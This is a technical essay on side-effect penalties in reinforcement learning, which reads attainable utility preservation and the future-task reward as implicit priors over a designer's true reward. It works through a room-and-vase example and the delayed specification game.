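# Impact penalties read as priors over the true reward: attainable utility preservation and future-task rewards

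## The two penalties and what it means to read them as priors

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns to act by collecting numerical reward. A side-effect penalty is a term in that reward that discourages damage the task does not require. It is needed because a reward that covers only the task assigns no value to anything else. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an example that later papers keep using. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything a robot might damage.

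In the simplest case, an agent earns reward only for crossing a room. A vase stands on the shortest path, so the agent breaks it. The designer notices and corrects the reward that evening, and the agent avoids vases from then on, but the first vase stays broken.

Two kinds of penalty are meant to discourage damage that would remain after the mistake in the reward is fixed. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes the agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, often random ones. The future-task reward rewards the agent for being able to complete tasks that might come next. Neither needs a list of fragile objects, because breaking a vase rules out every goal that involves the vase, which increases the AUP penalty and reduces the future-task reward.

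An agent might care about goals that nobody has given it because it does not know what its designer wants, and the extra goals stand for the possibilities. On this reading, the penalty is implicitly a probability distribution over the designer's true reward. Amodei and colleagues listed two separate remedies for side effects. An "impact regularizer" penalizes change to the environment, while "reward uncertainty" gives the agent a distribution over reward functions under which random changes are more likely to be bad than good. AUP and the future-task reward look like impact regularizers. The question is whether they are also forms of reward uncertainty and, if so, what assumptions about the designer they imply.

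### The room as a decision problem

The usual model is a Markov decision process. A state s records everything that matters at one moment, which here means where the agent stands and whether the vase is whole. An action a takes the world from one state to the next, and the outcome may be partly random. One action, the no-op, is to do nothing. A reward function R assigns a number to each state or to each state-action pair. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so a reward of 1 that arrives after N steps is worth γ^N now.

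The principal is the person or designer whose wants the agent should serve. The true reward is the function that captures those wants, and the agent does not know it at first. The agent instead has the stated reward, which the principal wrote down and which may be wrong or incomplete. In the room, the stated reward is 1 for reaching the far side, while the true reward also accounts for the vase.

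Both penalties rely mainly on two quantities. The optimal value V\*(s) of a reward function is the highest total discounted reward an agent could expect from state s onwards if it acted optimally for that function. The action value Q\*(s,a) is the same quantity with the first action fixed as a. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, also call the optimal value "attainable utility". That name is better here because V\* describes what an agent could achieve, not what it will do, so an agent may have high attainable utility for arranging flowers even if it never arranges any.

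In this example, whose numbers are invented, the discount factor γ is 0.9. Crossing over the vase takes two steps and going round it takes four, so the stated reward is worth 0.9² = 0.81 by the short path and 0.9⁴ = 0.656 by the long one. An agent with only the stated reward breaks the vase for a gain of 0.154.

A prior is a probability distribution over candidate true rewards, or over later tasks, that the agent holds before seeing any evidence. Suppose the principal may next want flowers in the vase, or may want the agent at a window on the far side of the room. A prior that gives each possibility a probability of one half is about the smallest useful example, and it works for both penalties.

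### The two penalties in their simplest form

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, write the AUP reward in this form:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R_{\text{env}}(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q^*_i(s,a) - Q^*_i(s,\text{no-op})\right|$$

R_env is the stated reward. The n functions in the sum are auxiliary rewards, which serve only to measure what the agent could still achieve. The formula takes the absolute difference between the attainable utility after action a and after doing nothing, for each auxiliary reward. It averages these differences, multiplies the average by a penalty weight λ, and subtracts the result from the stated reward. Because the differences are absolute, the formula penalizes gains in attainable utility as much as losses.

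Let the two auxiliary rewards be the flowers and the window. From where the agent stands, just in front of the vase, it could finish the flowers in three steps as long as the vase is whole, and reach the window in two steps by going over the vase. The first step of the detour leaves both goals three steps away. The action values are then:

| Auxiliary reward | No-op | Step onto the vase | Step round it |
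|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers in the vase | 0.656 | 0 | 0.656 |
| Agent at the window | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.656 |

Stepping onto the vase changes the two values by 0.656 and 0.081, an average of 0.369. Stepping around it changes them by 0 and 0.073, an average of 0.036. The penalty for breaking the vase is about ten times as large, although nobody told the agent that the vase was valuable. The 0.081 in that penalty comes from getting closer to the window.

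The future-task reward comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. The agent receives

$$r(s) + \beta\, D(s)\sum_i F(i)\, V^*_i(s)$$

where r is the stated reward for the current task, F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i, and V\*_i(s) is the attainable utility of that task from the present state. Each task is to reach one goal state, for a reward of 1, so its attainable utility is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps the goal is away. The weight β sets the importance of later tasks against the current one. D(s) equals 1 if the current task ends in state s, and 1 − γ otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues get this factor by reading the discount factor as the probability that the current task goes on for another step, so that 1 − γ is the chance that it stops and a new one begins.

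In every state, the agent earns a bonus for its average ability to do the tasks that might come next. Losing ability reduces the bonus, so the bonus acts as a penalty. Suppose the flowers and the window each have a probability of one half. On the square with the broken vase, the flowers are worth 0 and the window, one step away, is worth 0.9, for an average of 0.45. On the first square of the detour, each is worth 0.729. With β at 1 and D at 0.1, the bonus is 0.045 on the vase square and 0.073 on the detour square.

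Both formulas average attainable utility over several goals, but AUP scores an action by comparing it with the no-op, while the basic future-task reward scores a state without comparing it to anything. The basic version can reward an agent for stopping events it did not cause, such as a person eating food that some later task might need. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added a second version with a baseline, which is a default course of events such as the agent doing nothing.

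### What "implicit prior" means in regression

Statisticians have long read penalties as priors, and their standard case shows both what such a reading gives and where it can mislead. Linear regression chooses coefficients w that fit the data with the least squared error. Ridge regression adds a charge for large coefficients:

$$\min_w\; \mathcal{L}(w) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here L measures the misfit to the data as a negative log-likelihood, and κ is the penalty weight. Suppose that, before seeing the data, a statistician believes each coefficient follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/κ. The negative logarithm of that prior is the ridge penalty, up to a constant. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so minimizing the penalized misfit gives the most probable coefficients given the data.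 *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes ridge regression as assuming, before any data come in, that every coefficient is centred at zero, with κ setting the strength of that assumption.

A one-coefficient example illustrates the trade-off between fitting the data and staying near the prior's centre. With a single observation y and noise of variance 1, the penalized misfit is ½(y − w)² + ½κw², which is smallest at w = y/(1 + κ). If y is 2 and κ is 1, the estimate is 1, halfway between the observation and the prior's centre at zero. Someone who disagrees with that estimate can object to the prior. For example, if the coefficient is a physical constant known to lie near 5, zero is the wrong centre, and no choice of κ corrects that.

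Leaving the penalty out is also a choice of prior. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) shows that a uniform prior over the coefficients yields ordinary least squares. In the room example, the parallel is an agent with no side-effect penalty, which acts as if it were sure either that the stated reward is right or that no correction will ever reach it.

The regression literature also shows that a penalty alone does not determine a prior; one has to say what the estimator is meant to compute. *Bayesian $l_0$-regularized Least Squares* (2017) treats the solution of one penalized problem both as the most probable value under one prior and as the average value under a different, "implied" prior. *On bayesian estimation and proximity operators* (2018) notes that an estimator that computes the average can look like one that computes the most probable value under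 a "pseudo" prior, which differs from the real one except in the Gaussian case. The same paper suggests that it is more natural to choose the task and the prior first and then design the penalty from them. Reading an existing side-effect penalty as a prior reverses that order, so the penalty alone does not settle which prior it represents.

The analogy with ridge regression has a further problem. The ridge penalty and its prior are both defined over the coefficients, but a side-effect penalty applies to actions or states, while the prior we want is over rewards. Taking the exponential of minus the AUP penalty gives a weighting of actions, which doesn't help in learning what the principal wants. The link has to go through expected value instead. If the true reward is R_i with probability F(i), and the agent is about to learn which, then being in state s is worth the sum of F(i)V\*_i(s), and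 the weights F(i) are the prior. The future-task reward already contains this sum. AUP has equal weights of 1/n, but it compares each term with the no-op and takes the absolute value, and it is far from obvious that an expected value over rewards can account for those two steps.

### What a successful reading must supply

Reading a penalty as a prior requires a decision problem that specifies what the agent is uncertain about, when it learns more, and what it tries to maximize in the meantime. It also requires a distribution over true rewards or later tasks, and a proof that the penalized agent acts as a Bayesian agent would, meaning one that maximizes expected true reward under that distribution in that problem. Similarity between the two agents' formulas does not prove that they act the same way. Their objectives may differ by an added constant or a positive factor, since neither changes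 which course of action is best.

The prior has to come from the penalty's own components. In AUP these are the auxiliary rewards and their weights, and in the future-task reward they are the tasks and F. Without this requirement, a trivial prior would always fit. For example, a prior that puts all its probability on a reward equal in every state makes every behaviour optimal, including the penalized agent's, so it can't explain why the agent behaves as it does.

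The two families of penalties have different motivations. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, motivated attainable utility preservation (AUP) with an iterated game. The designers supply a reward function, the agent computes and follows the best policy for it, the designers correct the function, and the cycle repeats. The agent should keep regret low over the whole game, where regret is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the true reward from the start could have collected. Their example is a robotic factory assistant. Going to the wrong place is a tolerable mistake because a correction ends it, but breaking expensive equipment does harm in every later round.

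The argument then relies on the fact that damage to the true reward tends to damage many other rewards too. Spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, and broken machinery gets in the way of every product it could have made. An agent that protects its ability to serve arbitrary goals will therefore often protect its ability to serve the right one, "even without knowing anything about it". The auxiliary rewards are used to measure that general ability. Turner and colleagues do not assume that the correct reward is among them, and in their experiments they drew each state's auxiliary reward at random between 0 and 1. Read literally as a prior, such a set would usually give the true reward a probability of zero. Treating the set as a sample from a wider distribution avoids this problem, but Turner and colleagues do not make that claim in the 2019 paper. They come closest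 when they remark that, "loosely speaking", λ expresses the designer's belief about how far the stated reward may be wrong.

Turner (2022) later described the step from preserving random goals to preserving the correct one as a "hope" in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. In a 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues formalized the iterated game as the delayed specification game, in which the agent acts under a prior until the principal reveals the true reward. They found that its solutions look somewhat like AUP, but wrote that they had not derived any existing penalty as a solution and invited others to prove when AUP is one.

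Krakovna and colleagues called the rewards used in earlier approaches, including AUP, "somewhat ad-hoc" and set out to derive theirs from simple assumptions. Their agent faces two tasks in a row in the same environment. It knows the current task but not the next one, and nobody resets the environment in between, so if it breaks the vase now, it cannot put flowers in it later. For the unknown task they used a "simple uniform prior", under which every state of the environment is equally likely to be the next goal. This makes the prior explicit, but it is still unclear whether the rest of the formula fits it and whether what a principal wants even roughly resembles a uniform draw over states.

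Taking either penalty through the whole test involves six steps.

1. Set up the decision problem. For the room, this means saying when the principal returns, what the agent then learns, and what crossing quickly is worth until that moment.
2. Match the terms. Derive the Bayesian agent's objective and lay it beside the penalty, piece by piece, noting any piece with no counterpart.
3. Read off the prior. Ask what wants the auxiliary rewards or goal states represent, and whether anyone who keeps a vase in a room has wants like those.
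4. Set the weight. In a true match, λ or β follows from facts about the problem, such as how likely a correction is at each step, and is no longer a free setting.
5. Check the hidden assumptions, above all that the principal can still deliver the correction and that the agent's ability to reach a goal is the ability that matters.
6. Test the penalty on true rewards that the agent never saw.

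## Setting up the decision problem: an agent that learns the true reward later

A prior over true rewards does not, on its own, give an agent any reason to keep its options open. Suppose the agent holds a prior $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions and will never find out which of them is the true one. It has to pick a policy, meaning a rule that chooses an action in every state, and follow it whatever the principal really wants. The expected value of a policy π is then

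$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i R(s_i)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i \bar R(s_i)\Big], \qquad \bar R(s) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}[R(s)]$$

Here s_i is the state at step i, and R̄(s) is the mean reward of state s under the prior. The two sides are equal because expectation is linear and the states the agent visits cannot depend on a reward it never sees. The agent therefore behaves as if it were certain that R̄ is the true reward, and any two priors with the same mean lead to the same behaviour.

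The room with the vase shows how little protection this gives. The two routes and γ = 0.9 are as before. Let being on the far side pay 0.1 per step, which adds up to 1 from the moment of arrival, so the shortcut is still worth 0.81 and the detour 0.656. The principal certainly wants the agent across, but the agent does not know the principal's taste in flowers. With probability one half, flowers in the vase are worth another 0.1 per step. With probability one half the principal can't stand them, and they cost 0.1 per step. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the agent can get flowers into the vase by the next step wherever it stands, and without slowing down. A broken vase holds no flowers. (This case and its numbers are an illustration and come from no source.)

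On average, flowers are worth zero, so an agent that will never learn more breaks the vase and gains 0.154. It assigns a probability of one half to the principal wanting flowers, but it would never know whether to put them in the vase, and if it guessed, it would be as likely to lose reward as to gain the same amount.

A lopsided prior can change the result. If the probability that the principal likes flowers were 0.7, flowers would have a mean reward of 0.04 per step, or 0.36 in total from the next step on, and the agent would take the detour and fill the vase at once. It would preserve the vase only because it already has a use for it, and would still assign no value to keeping the vase as an option.

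Now suppose the agent has gone round the vase at even odds, and the principal turns up and tells it the truth. If the principal wants flowers, the agent puts them in, for a value of 0.9. Otherwise it leaves the vase empty, for a value of 0. Before the principal speaks, the intact vase is therefore worth 0.45 on average. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s)\big] \;\ge\; V^*_{\bar R}(s)$$

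where the left side is the value of learning the reward and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing without ever learning. On the far side of the room with the vase intact, the left side is 1.45 and the right side is 1. The two sides are equal when a single policy is best for every reward the agent considers possible. The agent also has to learn the reward while it can still act on it. A principal who explains everything after switching the agent off adds nothing to the value of the vase.

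### The same point in economics

Economists worked this out in the 1970s for decisions about land. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that even a risk-neutral planner will make irreversible decisions more often than is optimal if they replace every uncertain quantity with its expected value. An agent that maximizes R̄ while a correction is coming makes the same mistake. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can in some important cases lower its net benefit, so an efficient policy would generally restrict the activity somewhat.

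The extra value of keeping an asset until more is known came to be called quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, states that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how this idea relates to the theory of business investment, where a firm can gain by postponing an irreversible investment until it knows more about the returns.

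Whether a prior plus learning makes an agent cautious depends on the particular decision problem. *Option Value and Flexibility* summarizes the classical result as learning always favouring more flexible decisions, which is too strong as a general law. The result is safest when the choice is all or nothing, as with a vase. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) found that some of his own conclusions about option value needed changing once a developer could choose any level of development between none and full.

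### The delayed specification game

The delayed specification game of Turner and colleagues adds a moment at which the agent learns the reward. It is a kind of assistance game, in which a human and an AI system share a decision problem and a reward function, but only the human can see the reward function at first. Both know the prior $\mathcal{D}$ (not the factor D(s) in the future-task reward) and observe the state of the world at every step.

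The environment has finitely many states and actions. A candidate true reward function assigns each state a number within fixed bounds, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over these functions. At some step $t$, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{T}$ that does not depend on anything the agent does, the principal tells the agent the whole true reward function. Before then, the principal communicates nothing, and nothing else the agent sees carries information about the reward. The principal's message changes only what the agent knows.

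Turner and colleagues call the rule for the human simplistic, but they argue that it captures many real situations. An Uber driver without a passenger does not yet know the next route, but can wait where a range of likely customers would be quick to reach. The staff of an empty restaurant do not know the next order, but can prepare for several. In both cases, someone else later supplies the complete objective, and preparing beforehand is useful because it helps achieve that objective.

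Once the agent learns the true reward, it follows an optimal policy for that reward, so the only open question is how it should act before then. Turner and colleagues call its behaviour during this period the prefix policy. If a side-effect penalty is to be read as a prior, it has to produce a good prefix policy.

### What a prefix policy is worth

Fix the reveal at step t and the true reward as R. The agent follows the prefix policy π for the first t steps and collects R(s₀), R(s₁) and so on up to R(s_{t−1}), each discounted. At step t it is in state s_t, learns R, and from there collects the optimal value V\*_R(s_t), discounted by γ^t. Its total is

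$$\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i R(s_i) + \gamma^t V^*_R(s_t)$$

The agent does not know R while it follows π, so the chance of its being in any given state before the reveal is the same for every R. Averaging over the prior therefore turns each R(s_i) into the mean reward R̄(s_i), just as it did for the agent that never learned. It turns the last term into the average optimal value, written V\*_𝒟(s), which is the average of V\*_R(s) over all the rewards in the prior. Averaging over the reveal time as well gives

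$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\bar R(s_i)] \;+\; \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t)]\Big]$$

Only the mean reward matters before the reveal. The second term measures how well placed the agent is at the reveal, on average, to serve whatever the principal turns out to want. Breaking the vase lowers this term because V\*_𝒟 is lower in every state with a broken vase.

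Turner and colleagues state this result, their Theorem 2.7, in terms of a quantity called POWER:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

for γ strictly between 0 and 1, with limits covering the two ends. POWER is the average optimal value with two adjustments. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward of the present step, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ then converts a discounted total that begins at the next step into an average per step. On the far side of the room, POWER is 0.15 with the vase intact and 0.10 with it broken: 0.1 per step for being across in both cases and, if the vase is intact, another 0.1 for flowers half of the time.

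After multiplication by 1 − γ, which changes no decision, the value of a prefix policy becomes

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\bar R(s_i)]\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t,\gamma)]\Big]$$

POWER leaves out the reward at the reveal, so the first sum now runs up to t instead of t − 1 to include it. V\*_𝒟 is easier to handle in the rest of the analysis.

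If every state has the same POWER, the second term is the same for every policy, so the agent maximizes mean reward. The prior then gives it no reason for caution, because no action can reduce its POWER. If mean reward is the same in every state, only POWER matters. If the principal reveals the reward before the first step, every prefix policy is equally good, because the agent never uses the prefix policy.

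If the average of γ^t over reveal times t goes to zero, then in the limit the agent can do no better than to maximize R̄. Turner and colleagues say this happens as the expected reveal time goes to infinity, but that condition is not quite enough. Suppose the reveal comes at step 1 with probability one half and at step N otherwise. As N grows, the expected reveal time goes to infinity, yet the average optimal value at step 1 keeps a weight of γ/2 in the agent's objective. The average of γ^t does go to zero in the case they go on to study, where the reveal has the same chance at every step and that chance goes to zero.

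### A constant chance of a reveal

Suppose the principal reveals the true reward with the same probability p at each step, starting with step 1. The reveal time then follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p, and the probability that it equals t is (1 − p)^{t−1}p. Turner and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. First, the geometric distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution over whole numbers of steps with the same mean, so it adds the least information beyond the mean. A designer who knows only roughly when a correction will come could therefore use it. Second, it is memoryless, so however long the agent has waited, the remaining wait has the same distribution as at the start.

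With a constant p, the value of a prefix policy simplifies in three moves.

1. The agent collects R̄(s_i) under the prefix policy only if the reveal has not happened by step i, and the chance of that is (1 − p)^i. The mean-reward part is therefore the sum of (1 − p)^i γ^i R̄(s_i) over all steps. Writing γ′ for (1 − p)γ, this is an ordinary discounted sum with γ′ as the discount factor.
2. The reveal happens at step i with probability (1 − p)^{i−1}p, so the other part is the sum of (1 − p)^{i−1}p γ^i V\*_𝒟(s_i) from step 1 on. This equals p/(1 − p) times the sum of γ′^i V\*_𝒟(s_i).
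3. Multiply everything by 1 − p and add the constant pV\*_𝒟(s₀), which is the missing term for step 0. Neither change affects which policy is best, since every policy begins in s₀.

What remains is the expected sum of γ′^i R′(s_i) over all steps, where

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\,V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s), \qquad \gamma' = (1-p)\,\gamma$$

By Theorem 2.9, a policy that is optimal for the reward R′ at the discount factor γ′ is an optimal prefix policy in the delayed specification game. An agent that only maximizes R′ therefore acts as the Bayesian agent would, even if it knows nothing about the prior or the reveal.

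In principle, the theorem makes the problem much easier to solve. The original problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent cannot see everything that matters. Solving such problems is PSPACE-hard in general, so no efficient method is known, whereas ordinary Markov decision processes can be solved efficiently. However, the theorem does not make the reward R′ easy to compute, because V\*_𝒟 averages the solutions of a separate optimization problem for every reward in the prior.

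The discount factor falls from γ to (1 − p)γ, which Turner wrote in his thesis had come as a surprise. The drop comes from the first step of the derivation. A prefix policy controls what happens at step i only if the principal has not yet revealed the true reward, which has probability (1 − p)^i. V\*_𝒟 already includes what happens after the reveal, at the original discount factor γ.

Memorylessness allows a stationary policy, meaning one that chooses the same action whenever the agent is in the same state. An agent in front of the vase at step 0 and an agent in front of the vase at step 5 face identical futures as long as neither has heard from the principal. Without memorylessness, the best action can also depend on the time step. Suppose the principal is certain to return at step 12. At step 0 the intact vase is worth 0.45 × 0.9¹², or 0.127, which is less than the 0.154 the agent loses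 by taking the detour, so it takes the shortcut. If the agent is delayed and is still in front of the vase at step 5, the return is seven steps away and the vase is worth 0.45 × 0.9⁷, or 0.215, so the agent takes the detour.

With a constant p of 1/12, the mean wait is again twelve steps, but the agent now takes the detour at step 0. Early returns raise the average of γ^t more than late ones lower it, because γ^t falls steeply at first and then flattens. Choosing the geometric distribution on maximum-entropy grounds therefore makes the agent more protective of the vase than a fixed wait of twelve steps would.

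### When the detour wins

The room now has everything it needs for a full calculation. On the shortcut, the agent has broken the vase by step 1, before any reveal can help. The principal wants the agent across in any case, so the value of the shortcut is 0.81 whatever p is. On the detour, crossing is worth 0.656, and the intact vase adds 0.45 at the reveal, discounted by the average of γ^t:

$$0.656 + 0.45\cdot\frac{p\gamma}{1-(1-p)\gamma} = 0.656 + 0.45\cdot\frac{0.9p}{0.1+0.9p}$$

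The detour is better than the shortcut when p, the chance at each step that the true reward is revealed, is above about 0.058, which corresponds to a mean wait of about 17 steps. When p is lower, a Bayesian agent still breaks the vase, even though it knows the principal might want flowers.

The agent can also stand still until the principal returns. It earns nothing while it waits, but both routes stay open. The average optimal value of the starting position is 1.183. Half of the time, the principal dislikes flowers and the agent takes the shortcut for 0.81. The other half of the time, the agent takes the detour and fills the vase, for 0.656 + 0.9 = 1.556.

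| Chance p of a reveal per step | Mean wait in steps | Shortcut | Detour | Stand still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.810 | 0.693 | 0.098 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.810 | 0.869 | 0.560 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.810 | 1.024 | 0.968 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.810 | 1.061 | 1.064 |

The agent takes the detour when p is between 0.058 and about 0.95. Above that, standing still is best because the agent expects to learn the true reward almost immediately, and waiting one step loses less expected reward than committing to the detour when the principal may not care about the vase. The prior, the discount factor and the chance of a reveal determine these choices without a separate preference for low impact.

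### Rewriting the value as a penalty

The reward R′ adds a bonus, as the future-task reward does, whereas AUP subtracts a penalty. Turner and colleagues' Proposition 3.3 puts the solution of the game into a form closer to AUP's. Dividing R′ by 1 − p gives R̄(s) plus p/(1 − p) times V\*_𝒟(s). Now imagine a second run from the same starting state in which the agent follows a fixed policy π^∅, such as doing nothing, and let s_i^∅ be the state of that run at step i. Subtracting its average optimal value gives a new reward, R̃:

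$$\tilde R(s_i) = \bar R(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,\text{Loss}(s_i), \qquad \text{Loss}(s_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s_i^{\varnothing})\big] - V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s_i)$$

with γ′ as the discount factor. Loss(s_i) is an expected loss. It is the amount by which the agent's average ability to serve the true reward falls short of what it would have been at the same step in the do-nothing run, with gains on some rewards counting against losses on others. The factor in front of it, p/(1 − p), is the odds of a reveal at any one step.

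When p is 0.1, the odds are 1 to 9. In the do-nothing run, the agent stays in front of the intact vase forever, so the baseline value is 1.183 at every step.

| State | Mean reward | Average optimal value | Expected loss against doing nothing | Reward in Proposition 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the vase | 0 | 1.183 | 0 | 0 |
| On the broken vase | 0 | 0.900 | 0.283 | −0.031 |
| First square of the detour | 0 | 1.179 | 0.004 | −0.0005 |
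| Far side, vase broken | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.183 | 0.080 |
| Far side, vase intact | 0.1 | 1.450 | −0.267 | 0.130 |

This looks like an impact penalty. The formula penalizes the agent for stepping on the vase and continues to penalize it on the far side, where the broken vase reduces its reward from 0.1 to 0.080 per step. If the agent is on the far side with the vase intact, the expected loss is negative because the agent is better placed there than if it had stayed put. The formula rewards this improvement with a bonus, whereas AUP does not.

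Discounted at 0.81 per step, the rewards add up to 0.250 for the shortcut and 0.309 for the detour, so the detour's total is higher by 0.059. Without the baseline term, the totals are 0.941 and 1.001, and the margin is still 0.059, as it was when the two routes were compared directly. The margin stays the same because the do-nothing run begins from a fixed starting state and follows a fixed policy, so nothing the real agent does can alter it. Over a whole run, it therefore contributes the same amount to every policy's total. In their proof, Turner and colleagues say the step that introduces it "only subtracts a constant".

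The proposition holds when the second run follows any fixed policy, not just doing nothing. Suppose the agent in the second run walks straight over the vase. The totals become 0.345 for the shortcut and 0.405 for the detour, and the margin is still 0.059. The agent therefore protects the vase equally well whether its penalty uses breaking the vase or doing nothing as the baseline.

A baseline can affect behaviour only if it enters the formula in some other way. AUP, for example, brings the baseline in in two ways. It takes the absolute value of the difference, and it restarts the comparison from the agent's current state, so that the agent's past actions change the baseline.

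## Matching the future-task reward to a prior over tasks

Krakovna and colleagues built the future-task reward from an explicit distribution over tasks, so it should be easier to read as a prior than attainable utility preservation. The basic version has no baseline and follows from a simple process with two tasks.

### Two tasks in a row

The agent knows the reward r of the current task. The task ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, or when the agent reaches a terminal state such as the far side of the room. The principal then draws task i from the distribution F, and the agent heads for that task's goal state from wherever it is. If F is uniform, each of the |S| states is the goal with probability 1/|S|.

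The next task can be cut short in the same way. If its goal is N steps away, the task lasts long enough for the agent to reach it with probability γ^N. V\*_i(s) is the expected value of γ^N, so it is the probability that an optimal agent starting from s completes task i. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures a human's power with a quantity of almost the same form, but it takes the human's behaviour from a robot's model, and that behaviour need not be optimal.

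The current task is still running at step k with probability γ^k. Adding up what the agent can expect from both tasks gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k}\gamma^k\Big(r(s_k) + D(s_k)\sum_i F(i)\,V^*_i(s_k)\Big)\Big]$$

where the sum stops at a terminal state and D is 1 − γ before it and 1 at it. This is the future-task objective with β = 1. If r pays 1 for completing the current task, the total is the expected number of tasks completed out of two. (Krakovna and colleagues give the process and the reward. The sum and the room calculations that follow come from no source.)

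In the room, γ is still 0.9, and the next task is equally likely to be the flowers or the window. Both routes end at the window, and the flowers take three steps from any square as long as the vase is whole. An agent on the shortcut expects to complete 0.81 of the current task and 0.52 of the next one, or 1.33 in all. An agent on the detour expects to complete 0.66 and 0.83, or 1.49 in all. The agent therefore takes the detour, as it would for any β above about 0.5.

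A reviewer of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues asked whether such an agent would ever use eggs for breakfast when it might need them later for a cake. At β = 1 it usually would. Using the eggs lowers the expected number of completed tasks by at most the probability that the next task needs eggs. An agent that is sure to complete breakfast gains 1, so it gives up breakfast only if β is well above 1 or it is almost certain that somebody will want a cake.

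### Comparing the terms with the delayed specification game

Turner and colleagues wrote that, "to an approximation", Krakovna and colleagues had considered a special case of Theorem 2.9, in which the prior is uniform over reward functions that equal 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else. Turner and colleagues did not list the differences, so the table compares the terms side by side. It uses δ for the discount factor of the delayed specification game, to distinguish it from the γ of the future-task reward.

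| Term | Delayed specification game | Future-task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the wait ends | p at each step | 1 − γ at each step, 1 at a terminal state |
| Reward during the wait | Mean reward under the prior | Known reward r |
| Discount factor during the wait | (1 − p)δ | γ |
| Discount factor afterwards | δ | γ |
| Weight on later value | p/(1 − p) | β(1 − γ) |
| Pay for a goal state | 1 for every step there | 1, once |

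The game's two discount factors can't both match those of Krakovna and colleagues, who use γ both during the wait and afterwards. In the game, the factor is smaller during the wait than afterwards whenever p is above zero. Setting p to 1 − γ matches the factor during the wait only if δ is 1. The later value of a goal would then be the probability of ever reaching it, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) call undiscounted reachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Krakovna and colleagues' discount after the wait comes from the chance that the next task is cut short too. The game has no such chance, because the true reward holds forever once the principal has revealed it.

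This difference affects damage the agent could repair. Suppose mending the vase takes 20 steps. With γ at 0.9, a task that needs the vase whole drops in value from 1 to 0.12 when the vase breaks. With undiscounted reachability, the value stays at 1, and the agent has no reason to go round the vase. Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that discounting makes slow repairs count as a loss.

The weights also differ slightly. With p = 1 − γ, the game requires β to be 1/γ, or 1.11 when γ is 0.9, while the two-task process gives exactly 1. They differ because, in the state where the current task ends, the agent still collects r in the two-task process but already collects the true reward in the game. Either derivation fixes β, but Krakovna and colleagues choose it by trial, taking the highest value at which the agent still completes the current task.

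Rewarding the agent for every step in a goal state makes no difference if it can stay in any goal it reaches, because every value is multiplied by the same factor, 1/(1 − δ), for δ below 1. The factor is not the same for goals that the agent can't stay in, such as having a dish at a particular point on a moving belt. The agent in the two-task process can also make the next task start sooner by finishing the current one, whereas in the game it can't affect when the reveal comes.

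### The next task or the true reward

The largest mismatch is in the reward before the reveal. In the delayed specification game, the true reward is the same function before and after the agent learns it. If that function rewards a single state, with every state equally likely, its mean is 1/|S| everywhere. Because the mean reward is constant, only the agent's ability to earn reward after the reveal matters, so it would move to wherever the possible goals are closest on average. It would have no separate reason to cross the room, because r does not appear in its objective.

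The distribution F has two readings. In the next-task reading, the principal wants r now and will want something else later, and F describes the agent's beliefs about what that will be. In the true-reward reading, the principal has wanted one thing all along, r is a faulty description of it, and F describes the agent's beliefs about what it is.

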